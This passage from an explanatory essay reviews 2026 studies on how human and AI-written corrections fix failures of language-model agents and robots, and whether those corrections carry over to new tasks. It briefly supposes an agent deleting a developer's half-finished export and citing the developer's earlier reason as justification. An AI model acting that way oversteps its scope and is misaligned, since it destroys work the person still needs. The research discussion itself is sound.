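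In the invented example, the rarest failure mode occurs about once a month, so a team that ranked failures by frequency alone would correct it last. But if it destroys a day's work each time, it wastes about 460 minutes a month, nearly as much as the 480 minutes wasted by the second most common mode.

### How uneven are real failures?

Published data allow only a rough check on the 1/rank assumption. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) describes Forge, a system that improves a model's prompt by studying its failures, and reports the number of failures in each mode on four benchmarks. If the 1/rank assumption held, the ratio of failures in the most common mode to failures in the least common would equal the number of modes. The ratio was 20 for 21 modes in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and web apps, and 22 for 19 modes on HotPotQA,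 a test of questions about Wikipedia articles. The fit was worse on a mathematics test, where the ratio was 11 for five modes, and on a task of labelling financial figures, where it was eight for 12 modes.

A ratio between the two extremes provides little information about the modes in between, and a language model decided where one mode ended and the next began. Still, the invented frequencies don't look wildly unrealistic. After several rounds of improvement, the four ratios had fallen to between 4 and 11. This is expected if the most common failures are eliminated first, and it suggests that careful selection helps most at the start.

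### Finding failures that stand for many others

A team can begin by reading a random sample of failures from its log. Random sampling is the only method here that preserves how often each kind of failure occurs. In the invented example, though, a sample of 100 failures would still miss the tenth most common kind about 14% of the time. Reading that sample at two minutes per failure would take more than three hours, about as long as six or seven corrections. The log also contains only failures that somebody noticed and mentioned.

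Clustering sorts the failures into modes by cause. Grouping them by topic doesn't work well, because failures on the same subject can have unrelated causes and failures with the same cause can look quite different. Yuan and Qian have a language model read each failed attempt, along with a record of what the agent did and the benchmark's feedback. The model compares the failure with a catalogue of known modes, each with a name and a short description. It then adds the failure to a mode, improves the description of one that nearly fits, or creates a new mode if no existing description covers the cause.

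In one run, the agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it had read only the first page of results. Later it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, and for the same reason it accepted only two of the ten that qualified. Yuan and Qian's system filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", and a single instruction to read every page of results could fix both. Clustering by topic would probably have put one under music and the other under payments.

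Forge then uses the modes to write new training tasks, including some that show where a lesson stops applying. For example, the model once answered "Michael J. Fox" when the benchmark's expected answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". One new task asked for another actor's full name, so the same lesson applied. A second gave Whoopi Goldberg's birth name and asked for her professional name, so a model that had learned "always give the full name" would fail.

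Across eight benchmarks, the model averaged 55.7% with its original prompt and 64.2% after ordinary prompt improvement. Adding tasks generated from random training examples lowered the average to 62.4%. Tasks based on the failure modes raised it to 68.2%, and the deliberate variations brought it to 72.2%. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters more than their number, although the random tasks came from ordinary training examples, not randomly chosen failures. Benchmarks supplied all the feedback, so the experiment didn't test how well people choose examples.

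### Searching for failures before users meet them

A team can also look for failures that nobody has reported yet. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*ProbeLLM*, 2026) built a program that keeps writing new test questions for a language model and concentrates on areas where the model fails. It starts from questions the model got wrong on an existing benchmark. At each step, it either moves to a topic unlike those it has tried or makes a small change to an earlier question.

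To decide which question to build on next, the program gives each candidate $v$ the score

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N(v)$ is the number of new questions it has already derived from $v$, $E(v)$ is how many of those the model failed, and $N(u)$ is the same count for the question $u$ from which $v$ came. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the program favours unexplored questions. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $N(u)$ is 12. A question with six failures in ten tries scores 1.10, and one with a single failure in two tries scores 1.61. The program picks the second, because two tries are too few to judge it by.

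A second language model writes each new question and uses web searches and small programs to establish the right answer. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the questions answerable and about 94% of the reference answers correct. Each test case cost less than ten cents.

To group the failures, the program combines each question with a description of the mistake, turns the text into a list of numbers so that similar failures end up close together, and looks for dense groups. A language model then receives a few typical failures from each group and a few from its edge. The edge failures are paired with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, which helps the language model describe the limits of the failure. A person would also need to know these limits to write a correction with the right scope.

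For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the search found 19 groups, compared with four among the model's failures on existing benchmarks. But for the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group.

A search of this kind also can't rank failures by how often users meet them, because it looks for whatever the model gets wrong. One of the groups for GPT-5.2, for instance, concerned hyperfine splitting in a specialised form of spectroscopy, and correcting that failure would help very few people. The search is also limited to questions with a verifiable answer, which excludes most disagreements about what counts as a temporary file. It works better as a supplement to sampling, especially for harmful failures too rare to show up in a small log.

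Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures they had found, mixed with questions the models had answered correctly to preserve their existing performance. On a test made up mostly of difficult questions, scores rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 questions, then levelled off and fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that further failures were mostly redundant. Performance on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

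The plateau is consistent with a moderate number of examples covering most of the main failure modes. But the difficult test questions came from the same search as the training questions, so the gains show only that training repaired this kind of failure. They also don't mean that 150 to 200 human corrections would be enough, because a language model graded the answers, nobody corrected anything, and some of the training questions hadn't produced failures.

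### Failures that one sentence can fix

Even a common and harmful failure is a poor choice if the available kind of correction can't reach it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, studied this in robots whose control model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They ran two such models on 90 simulated tasks that were not in their training data, and one annotator sorted the instructions on which they failed into four groups:

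| Failure | Share of failing instructions, by model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task | 47% and 50% | Told to take the middle bowl of a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image |
| Perception failure | 25% and 22% | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% and 22% | The robot reaches the right object but doesn't move down far enough to grasp it |
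| Planning over several steps | 5% and 7% | The robot finishes the first step and abandons the second |

The method fixes only execution misalignment. It can make the robot reach further, for example, but can't redirect it to another bowl. A person watches a failed attempt once and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and software adds that adjustment to the robot's own movements whenever it performs the task. The robot's weights stay the same.

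In simulation, retrying failed attempts with the push recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. Kwon and colleagues did not test plain retries, so some of these might have succeeded without a correction. The results on a real robot arm are more convincing. After the researchers moved its base, the arm picked up and placed an object in 10 of 30 attempts without corrections and in all 30 with them. A repeat under another condition gave the same result. With an unfamiliar object, corrections raised the number of successes from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot never got beyond the first step of folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with or without corrections.

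The finding that only about a quarter of failing instructions are fixable is specific to this method. A coding agent can understand "the other folder" as a change of target, so plain-language corrections can probably fix a larger share of its failures, though not those caused by missing information.

A correction can also do harm when it applies to attempts that would have succeeded anyway. If a task fails with probability $p$, the correction rescues a failing attempt with probability $\rho$ and ruins a successful one with probability $\beta$, the success rate changes by

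$$\Delta = p\,\rho - (1-p)\,\beta.$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in the search formula.) Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, for a net loss of three successes. The correction would have been useful only if it were applied after a failure. The more reliable a system already is, the more important it is that a correction not disrupt attempts that would have succeeded without it.

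### Eight corrections against fine-tuning

*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tries to make each correction of a robot more useful by recording when it should apply. A person takes control when the robot is about to fail, steers it to safety and describes the problem, for example that the mug must not hit the coffee machine's steam handle. A language model that can also interpret images then proposes a small program that checks whether the correction is relevant and penalises the behaviour to avoid.

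The system tests this program against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction, and the program must raise an alarm before the moment the person stepped in. If the program fails either test, the language model revises it. Later, when the condition holds, the robot predicts the results of several possible movements and picks the one with the lowest cost.

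On a simulated task with a mug and a coffee machine, this method succeeded in 84% of 25 held-out scenes after eight corrections. Fine-tuning on human corrections reached 28%. Bahety and colleagues say in one place that fine-tuning used the same number of corrections, and in another that it used three times as many. Either way the gap is large, though it amounts to 21 scenes against seven on a single task. The method also used the simulator's own physics to predict the results of each movement, an advantage no real robot has.

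In Bahety and colleagues' tests on real robots, three to six corrections per task raised average progress through the task from 35.1% to 61.0%. But a single correction includes a takeover, a description in words and a label that groups it with earlier corrections of the same type. The person therefore does some of the diagnosis that Yuan and Qian leave to a language model, and Bahety and colleagues don't report how long this work takes.

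### What effort has anyone measured?

The assumption with the least evidence in the invented example is that each correction takes 30 minutes. Kwon and colleagues wrote each correction for the real robot in 40 to 80 seconds. However, they had designed the system and ran no user study, so other people would probably be slower, and writing is only part of the work of making a correction.

Baumann and colleagues timed whole coding sessions. The median was 5.5 minutes per 100 lines of saved code when the developer and the agent both contributed, and 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote practically everything. These times include the agent's own work and leave out anything the developer did before or after the session, so the time spent on corrections is unknown. Their count of interruptions doesn't measure it either, since an interruption can take a second or lead to an hour of explanation.

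In a user study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress. For every participant, interventions were longer than demonstrations, relative to the length of the best possible solution, possibly because a person who takes over has to start from whatever awkward position the robot is in. Only 52% to 70% of the corrective actions were better than what the robot would have done, so counting interventions overstates how much useful teaching took place.

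Intervening more often isn't always better. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that the operator complete the first three to five attempts, then let the robot explore within safe limits, even after it goes badly off course. The operator should take over for a full attempt only after five failures in a row. This advice is based on the researchers' experience training robots, and they admit that operators can't follow it strictly. It also suits a robot in a laboratory much better than an agent with access to a customer database.

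Another common measure is how much intervention a system still needs after training. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and call for human help. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an earlier system called Sirius. *ARMADA* needed more help than Sirius at the start, which left more room for improvement. A lower rate should allow one person to supervise more robots, but the rate doesn't include the time people spend watching or waiting for a call.

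Many papers report effort only as a number of examples. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) tested robots on four tasks with different amounts of recorded human intervention. Average success was 69% without any, 78.5% with ten recorded episodes per task, 87% with 30 and 90.5% with 50. The first ten episodes therefore removed about 31% of the failures, and all 50 removed about 69%. These figures are close to the 35% and 64% for random corrections in the invented example. That may be a coincidence, because one episode doesn't correspond to one failure mode, but the robot results do show diminishing returns. Readers can't convert episodes, or tokens in a training set, into hours of work without knowing how long they took to produce.

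Simulated feedback, such as the style comments of Kleine Buening and colleagues or the maze corrections of Kumar and Cohen, takes no human time. It can show how much information a learner needs, but not how long people would take to provide it.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many minutes users of a deployed language model spend noticing and diagnosing failures and checking and maintaining corrections, or of how often they intervene per hour of supervised work. A company could collect both fairly easily by asking a sample of users to keep a record for a few weeks. Until somebody does, a break-even calculation for a real coding agent must rely on a guess.

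*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that they keep watching an agent after giving it a task and step in mostly when it departs from the intent, scope or direction of their request. They want it to pause at the points where they have seen agents go wrong. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. Such pauses would reduce the work of noticing failures, but each one also interrupts the developer.

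### What AI-written corrections save

If an AI system did most of the diagnosing and writing, and people needed only five minutes per correction instead of 30, correcting any of the 100 failure modes in the invented example would save at least as much time within a month as the correction took. Some robot systems go further and use no human corrections once training has started.

*Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to correct a robot's failures. The agent compares failed attempts with successful ones and looks for the moment when things went wrong, which may come well before the visible failure. For example, a robot may drop an object because it gripped it badly several seconds earlier. The agent groups failures with similar causes, writes a program that takes over from that moment, and tests it in a simulator until it works on most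 of the group. The successful repairs then become training data for the robot.

On ten simulated tasks, the robot's success rate rose from 79.4% to 87.8%. Training only on its own successful attempts gave 81.4%, so most of the gain came from the repairs. On three tasks the robot had never completed, its success rate rose to 30%. Some of the repaired failures persisted after training. On a task with two moka pots, one kind of failure fell from 22% of attempts to none, but another fell only from 10% to 8%.

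Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real robots in *Learning from Failure*. Their system learned how actions change a scene from videos of people. For each failed attempt, it found a similar moment in a successful one, generated several alternative actions, predicted their results and trained the robot on the most promising action. No expert supplied corrections during this improvement phase. The robot's average success rate on seven tasks was 81%, compared with 40% for a robot trained only on the initial human demonstrations.

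AI-written corrections don't always work. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, to watch the same videos as the human corrector and write the same kind of correction. Its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. They conclude that the person contributed a sense of how large the error was and when it occurred. This is a weak test of what AI can do because it used a small model and a simple prompt. The agent in Teng and colleagues' experiments had much better tools for trying out its ideas.

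People also did a lot of work before these systems could run. For Teng and colleagues' system, people provided the simulator, the tools, a description of each task and a test of whether the robot had succeeded. For Chen and colleagues' system, people operated the robots by remote control to produce the first demonstrations. This work is worthwhile if a system will perform the same tasks thousands of times, but much less so for a preference that matters to one developer.

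A malformed command produces an error message, so coding agents can detect some of their own mistakes. In 91% of the episodes where Tang and colleagues could see who resolved the problem, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself without a complaint in only 3% of these episodes, but in 20% of those involving malformed commands and similar errors. The conversation showed a resolution in fewer than one in ten episodes, so these shares may not hold for the rest.

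An AI system can write a correction for leftover files in seconds and test it on a hundred invented projects, but those projects won't show whether a particular developer wants to keep a conversion script.

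## Do corrections carry over to new tasks?

In the invented example, coverage was ten times higher if each correction removed a whole failure mode than if it was only a patch. Real corrections fall somewhere between the two, and we can find out where only by testing whether they carry over to new tasks.

Tests of whether corrections carry over are easy to get wrong, because the agent might have done well on the later task without the correction. In a fair test, the agent attempts a task that differs from the corrected one under three conditions: with no memory, with a record of the original failure, and with a record of the same episode that also includes the correction and the accepted result. Comparing the agent's results with the two records shows whether adding the correction improved the memory, while comparing its results with the corrected record and with no memory shows whether it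 should use the memory at all.

Ideally the agent attempts each target task several times, because an agent's results can vary between attempts. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) ran an agent twice on the same 100 tasks, with no memory either time, and the outcomes differed on 17 tasks.

It also matters how far the later task is from the corrected one:

| Later task | After the correction about temporary files |
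|---|---|
| The same case | The same checkout bug comes back |
| A close variant | Another bug on the checkout page |
| A new task of the same kind | A bug in the shop's search function |
| A new kind of task | Moving the customer records to another database |

### The same case again

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a corrected agent avoids repeating the same mistake. It used a method called Self-Direction, in which the agent corrects itself. When an attempt fails, the agent learns only that it failed and roughly how, for example that it ran out of steps. It rereads its own session, writes up to 24 short examples of a better procedure, and uses them to train a small add-on to its weights, leaving the original weights unchanged. Software stores the add-on and loads it when the agent retries the same task or one with a similar description.

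The team tested Self-Direction on 185 tasks that the agent had failed, taken from tests of web research, office tools and command-line work. They gave the agent each task on three further occasions and, for comparison, let the unmodified agent try again. Both had up to two attempts per occasion. The percentages in the paper imply that plain retrying solved 42 of the tasks on the first occasion and Self-Direction solved 52, a modest difference. But only 18 of the 42 tasks solved by retrying were solved on all three occasions, compared with 35 of the 52 (about two thirds) solved with Self-Direction.

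The agent still couldn't reliably avoid 150 of the 185 old mistakes. Most of Self-Direction's advantage over retrying came from web research, where it solved 20 of 101 tasks every time and retrying solved seven. On the 44 command-line tasks, Self-Direction solved seven every time and retrying solved six. Human corrections might last longer because they could contain far more information than "wrong answer", but the experiment doesn't test that. It also relies on a grader that notices every failure, and users don't notice every failure.

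### Close variants

Bahety and colleagues tested one correction to a robot, about keeping clear of a coffee machine's steam handle, in ten new scenes. In each scene, they steered the robot towards the handle by remote control. The stored program detected the danger and prevented the failure all ten times. The layout varied, but the machine and the danger were the same. The test also only required the robot to avoid the handle for 100 steps, which is easier than finishing the task.

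The one-sentence corrections that Kwon and colleagues gave their robot were not designed to carry over. A person has to write a new one whenever the task changes or the workspace shifts.

### The same episode before and after repair

Zhang and Lin provide the most careful test of whether corrections carry over to new tasks of the same kind. In their experiment, an agent attempts a source task and fails. A simulated user gives feedback and the agent tries again, until its work passes or it has had ten rounds. The agent then attempts a target task under each of the three conditions described above.

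The study used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of office workflows in insurance and consulting, and 100 pairs from APEX-Agents, where agents do professional work such as financial models and legal analyses. The APEX pairs had two settings. In one, the agent inherited the files it had changed during the source task, and in the other it received only text. ThinkingBox and the two APEX settings each had 11 conditions, for a total of 3,300 runs.

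The memory came in several forms. The full record contained the agent's actions, what it saw, and any feedback. The written lessons were a model's summary of general procedures and rules, and the mixed form added concrete details.

| What the agent remembered | Office workflows | Documents, with files | Documents, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Full record, failure only | 23% | 42% | 45% |
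| Full record, repaired | 67% | 41% | 45% |
| Written lessons, failure only | 35% | 39% | 44% |
| Written lessons, repaired | 64% | 42% | 45% |
| Mixed form, failure only | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| Mixed form, repaired | 60% | 45% | 40% |

In the office workflows, the full record of a failure lowered success from 42% to 23%, and the repaired record raised it to 67%. In the document settings, none of the repaired records beat a fresh start by more than one point. Similarly, *TellOnce* found small first-attempt gains on new coding tasks.

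The jump from 23% to 67% overstates what the repair added. Replacing the failed record with the repaired one turned 46 failures into successes and two successes into failures. On 22 of those 46 tasks, the agent had also succeeded with no memory. The failed record had made the agent fail these tasks, and deleting it would have worked as well as repairing it. On the other 24 tasks, the agent had failed both with no memory and with the failed record, and succeeded only with the repaired one.

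Coverage is the share of the agent's failures without memory that the repaired record prevents. Without memory, the agent failed 58 of the office tasks. The repaired record prevented 31 of these failures, a coverage of 53%, and caused six new ones. In the text-only document setting, it prevented 11 of 53 failures and caused 13 new ones.

The gain from repair alone would also be a poor basis for choosing what to store. The full record gains 44 points and the written lessons gain 29, but the repaired versions differ by only three points. The full record gains more mostly because it does more damage before the repair.

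### Procedures carry over, local choices get in the way

Two of the traces that Zhang and Lin examined suggest why results differed so much between the office workflows and the documents. In an insurance case, the customer in the source task had a policy that had lapsed eight days earlier, within the 30-day limit for reinstatement. The customer in the target task was 35 days past cancellation, so the agent had to refuse, and it did in every run they inspected. Both tasks also required the agent to open a ticket, act on the request and then close the ticket. The agent followed this procedure when it had lessons from the repaired episode. With no memory, or with written lessons from the failed episode, it created a ticket already marked as solved.

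This one rule accounts for much of the gain. The agent broke the ticket procedure on 55 of the 100 office tasks with the full record of the failed episode, and on two with the repaired record. Of the tasks where the violation disappeared, 37 passed and 17 still failed for other reasons, so the ticket procedure was involved in most of the 46 improvements. The result depends on a benchmark in which one correctable failure is very common. A house rule like this is well suited to correction because an agent is unlikely to guess it from general knowledge.

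The document case involved valuing a company by discounting future money to its value today. The target request specified mid-year discounting, which treats each year's money as arriving halfway through the year. In the source task, the user had accepted work that discounted the final value over full years, and the written lessons recorded that the user had approved this. The agent calculated the result over both 5.5 and six years and delivered the six-year version. Its two main figures were 40.45 and 44.83 instead of 41.62 and 46.22. The agent passed this task with no memory and with every form of the failed record, but scored zero with every repaired form.

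The agent had the right answer and apparently set it aside because an earlier user had approved something else. An agent that deletes the developer's half-finished export because the developer once approved deleting three scripts makes the same kind of mistake. Zhang and Lin caution that one trace can't show whether the note of approval caused the choice or how often this happens. In the text-only setting, the average stayed flat because the full record turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures.

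A repair can also teach the agent to be more careful about scope. In another document task, the mixed record of the failure led the agent to combine three product lists totaling 4,900 rows. The repaired version led it to use only the 2,500-row list named in the request.

Zhang and Lin propose storing each lesson with the requirement that justified it and the files it depended on, so that the agent can check whether they still apply. They have not tested the idea. Their proposal partly resembles training a model on the reasons for a correction, since in both cases the lesson includes more than the accepted answer.

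The form of the lesson also matters. Zhang and Lin compared a short summary of the accepted work with the same summary plus the actions the agent had taken. Adding the actions raised success from 56% to 67% in the office workflows and from 40% to 52% in the text-only document setting, though 52% is only five points above a fresh start. In two of the office tasks, the summary included an instruction to set the ticket type to "task", but the agent set the field only when it could also see the actions. This looks like the gap between access and compliance that *TellOnce* found with written rules.

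Shorter lessons may also carry over better. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), skills drawn from whole tasks often hurt later work, while skills drawn from subtasks helped on average. A lesson from a whole task probably includes more choices that are specific to that task and cause trouble in others.

### How firm is the result?

Zhang and Lin ran each target only once per condition, so they can't separate the effect of a memory on a particular task from ordinary variation between runs. They also planned the analysis after the fact. If the 100 office tasks are independent, the advantages of all three repaired forms are very unlikely to be due to chance, even after adjusting for the study's 24 main comparisons. But the tasks may not be independent, because they fall into 15 families with shared workflows, and one lesson may help a whole family.

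Treating the families as the units of analysis weakens the evidence a lot. The probability of a difference at least as large as the 44-point gain arising by chance is about 0.5% before adjusting for the 24 comparisons and 12% after. No comparison passes the usual 5% threshold after that adjustment. The gain stays between 41 and 48 points when any one family is left out, so its direction is probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 25 to 56 points.

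The feedback was also better than most users could give. For the office tasks, the simulated user saw the agent's actions and how its result differed from the expected one, and had to name the earliest mistake without revealing the answer. The source tasks were all failures that feedback could repair, and one round was enough in 78 of the 100. The agents ran on small, fast DeepSeek models, and a stronger model might be better at noticing that an approved convention conflicts with a new request.

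### Ten failures and 1,270 new tasks

A system can also turn failures into changes to the harness, the code that runs around an agent. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, here called the editor, to do this. The editor reads records of an agent's failures and writes code that can add guidance at the start of a task, give a hint before a decision, block or change an action, or help the agent recover from a bad result. The agent's own weights stay the same.

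To test transfer, Shao and colleagues gave the editor ten failures from each of three benchmarks: online shopping, household chores in a text-based world, and database work. The editor wrote one edit per benchmark, and the agent then attempted the remaining 1,270 tasks. They repeated this with three different sets of failures. Success on the held-out tasks rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points, or about 113 more tasks completed, with edits based on only 30 failures. Success fell when two much larger general-purpose models wrote the edits from the same failures.

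In a separate test, the editors wrote a new edit for each small batch of tasks, and the agent then attempted the same batch again. The comparison is rough because the first column weights the three benchmarks equally, while the second weights every task equally.

| Who wrote the edits | Change on the tasks that supplied the failures | Change on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The trained editor | +9.3 | +8.9 |
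| Qwen3.5-397B | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.6 | −0.4 |

The two general models wrote edits that helped slightly where the failures had occurred but had no effect or did harm elsewhere. A team that tested an edit only on the failures that prompted it would have kept it.

However, the trained editor had already practised on thousands of other tasks from the same three benchmarks, with a reward for raising the agent's success, so the ten failures were not its only source of information. A control where it wrote edits without seeing any failures would show how much the failures contributed. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to draw general lessons from failures, but weaker evidence that ten failures are enough for a new environment.

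Individual edits suggest that corrections generalise better when they act on facts the software can check than when they override the agent based on a guess. One edit for the shopping tasks blocked the agent from pressing "Buy Now" if the price exceeded the budget or if a required option, such as a colour, was still unselected. In one batch, full successes rose from two in ten to five in ten, and neither of the original successes was lost. An edit that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote for the household tasks forced the agent to take whatever action the software guessed was right for the current stage. On tasks with two objects, it made the agent put down the first before collecting the second, and success in that batch fell from seven in ten to zero.

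Agents may learn general lessons better from successes than from failures. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), agents that learned from successful sessions did best on held-out tasks across four test websites. Agents that learned from failures did better on held-out tasks when they could use feedback to investigate what had gone wrong.

### When people give the corrections

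Simulated users or automatic graders supplied the feedback in all of these agent experiments. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with six people and a robot arm. A language model writes the program that controls the arm. When the program fails, the person says what to change, for example "grasp the cup from the top", and the model rewrites the program. The system also stores the lesson as a skill (a short note with sample code) and shows the model every stored skill before it writes another program.

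Participants worked on two tasks, standing a cup upright on a table and standing a pasta box upright on a shelf. With no stored skills, the robot asked for a correction 4.67 times per trial on average. With the skills from the participant's previous task, it asked 0.83 times, and three of the six participants didn't have to correct it at all. In trials where nobody could help, the robot never completed the box task without stored skills, but with the skills from the cup task it succeeded for four of the six participants.

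This is the most direct evidence that a person's corrections on one task save effort on another, but the study is very small. If the skills made no difference, a split as lopsided as four to zero would still occur about one time in eight. Chen and colleagues chose the two tasks because they cause similar problems, such as a poor grip or a drop from too high, and they counted requests for help rather than minutes of work.

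The number of corrections seems to have mattered. The robot failed with the box for two of the three participants who had given only one correction on the cup task, but succeeded for all three who had given two or more. The robot's choice of grip varied at random, and if a grip happened to work on the cup, nobody corrected it and no skill about gripping was added to the store.

Corrections carry over partly because the model that interprets them generalizes them. One person told the robot to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while it was still high enough to fall. The model turned this into a skill for placing any object on a surface of uncertain height, in which the arm moves down until it meets resistance and then the gripper opens. This works because boxes, cups and trays obey the same physics. A developer's preferences about files may differ between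 projects, so a rule generalized from one project may not hold in the next.

In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), a robot using an earlier language model stored what it had learned from corrections on one task and then attempted a related one. Across four types of task, it needed an average of 0 to 0.67 further corrections, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a reduced version of the system. The researchers chose the tasks themselves and ran each scenario three times.

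### A new kind of task

There is much less evidence about tasks of a different kind. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a direct change to a robot model's weights that stopped it from misreading one instruction. The researchers then ran the altered model on 15 other tasks, and it improved on two. On one of them, picking up a pair of glasses, the robot went from 22 successes in 64 attempts to 44. The other 13 tasks showed no significant change, and the robot still failed every time it had to put a cube to the right of a bowl. The fix was useful, but it was far from a general improvement in following instructions.

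Kansal and colleagues tested whether lessons from one category of office task helped with another. The agent solved 18 of 24 workflow tasks at the first attempt, and lessons from operations tasks helped it solve three of the remaining six. Some of those three might have succeeded on a second attempt without lessons, but the team made that comparison only for web research questions. On 86 harder web research questions, the agent solved nine that it had first failed when given lessons from easy questions, and two when it simply tried again.

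In both tests the agent used a stored lesson only after its first attempt had failed. This protects its performance on tasks it can already do, but the lessons improve the second attempt without preventing the first failure. A developer would still find the scripts in the folder and have to point them out, unless an automatic check detected them first.

Using a lesson on the wrong task can be worse than having none. On the web research questions, the agent recovered 27.7% of its failures with the full method. When Kansal and colleagues gave it the least similar lesson in the store, it recovered 9.6%, less than when it tried again without a lesson. Their system therefore looks for a lesson whose original task has a description similar to the new task's.

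But similar tasks can call for different choices. In 42 of Zhang and Lin's document pairs, the source and target tasks involved the same calculation, model or legal test. The agent solved 20 of these target tasks with no memory and 21 with the full repaired record as text. When it was also given the files from the source task, it solved 14.

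## Does explaining the reason work better than fixing the case?

In Zhang and Lin's valuation task, the agent's notes recorded that a user had approved full-year discounting, but not why. If the user had added "because this client's auditors insist on it," the agent could have worked out that the approval didn't apply to another client who requested mid-year discounting.

The case for giving reasons starts from ambiguity. One example fits many rules, as with the three leftover scripts, and a stated reason is further evidence about which rule the person has in mind. Let $e$ be the example, $s$ the stated reason, and $A$ and $B$ two candidate rules. By Bayes' rule,

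$$\frac{P(A\mid e,s)}{P(B\mid e,s)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}\times\frac{P(s\mid A,e)}{P(s\mid B,e)}.$$

For the three scripts, the middle ratio is 1, but the last ratio can still change the odds. If a developer who wants rule $A$ is five times as likely to give this reason as one who wants rule $B$, the reason multiplies the odds of $A$ over $B$ by five.

A reason can also point to behaviour that the learner had no rule for. Suppose the developer writes, "Delete your temporary files before you finish, because nobody will need them again." On the database task, the agent should then keep the conversion script, which the developer will run on the live data, and the half-finished export, but it can delete the test database. None of the four rules in the earlier table gives this combination. The drawback is that the agent now has to judge what people will need. If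 it wrongly decides that nobody needs the export, it will delete the file and can use the developer's reason to justify doing so.

### Naming the misconception

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of this idea on programs that classify images. A program trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds may rely on the background, because most waterbirds in its training photographs are on water. It then misclassifies a waterbird in a forest. The usual remedies require people to label the backgrounds of many photographs. With Clarify, a person instead describes the pattern of errors in a few words.

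The tool shows photographs from one class, with correctly classified ones on the left and misclassified ones on the right. The person completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", for example with "forest". A second model, trained to match pictures with text, measures how well each photograph fits the phrase. The tool then shows how well the phrase separates the errors from the successes, and the person can try another phrase.

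Software uses the finished phrase to split that class's training photographs into those that match it, $D_{>}$, and those that don't, $D_{\le}$. It retrains the last layer of the classifier $f$ to minimise

$$\max\big(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\le})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average error on a group. Suppose that 950 waterbirds are on water and 50 are in forests. A classifier that relies on water might get all of the first group right and 40 of the second wrong, for an overall error of 4% and a worst-group error of 80%. One that looks at the bird might get 10% of each group wrong. Ordinary training prefers the first classifier because its overall error is lower, and Clarify's training prefers the second. The person adds no new photographs and relabels none.

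Lee and colleagues recruited 26 online workers in the United States with some programming experience. The workers saw the bird photographs and a set of celebrity portraits. For the portraits, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, which it had learned to associate with women. The workers spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each set. The next table gives accuracy on the worst group, followed by overall accuracy.

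| Training | Information beyond class labels | Birds | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 63.4% / 96.0% | 31.1% / 95.4% |
| Equal weight for each class | None | 48.6% / 95.2% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | A short phrase | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | A short phrase | 82.5% / 90.7% | 88.8% / 92.9% |
| Group DRO, an existing method | A group label for every image | 81.3% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 91.8% |

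The best phrases worked about as well as labelling every image. But on the bird images, the average participant's phrase raised accuracy on the worst group by only six points and lowered overall accuracy by 12 points. The averages also count only each participant's most effective phrase, which takes group labels to identify. A real user sees only the tool's own score, so they would probably do somewhat worse.

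The 2.7-minute figure is a rare measurement of how long human correction takes, but it leaves out much of the work. The tool had already separated the errors from the successes, using photographs that somebody had labelled. Some participants still struggled, either writing phrases that merely described the class or noticing only large, obvious objects.

Lee and colleagues then used the tool themselves on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and found 31 misconceptions. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% but lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. So the classifier still failed on most of these photographs after it was given a correct description of the problem.

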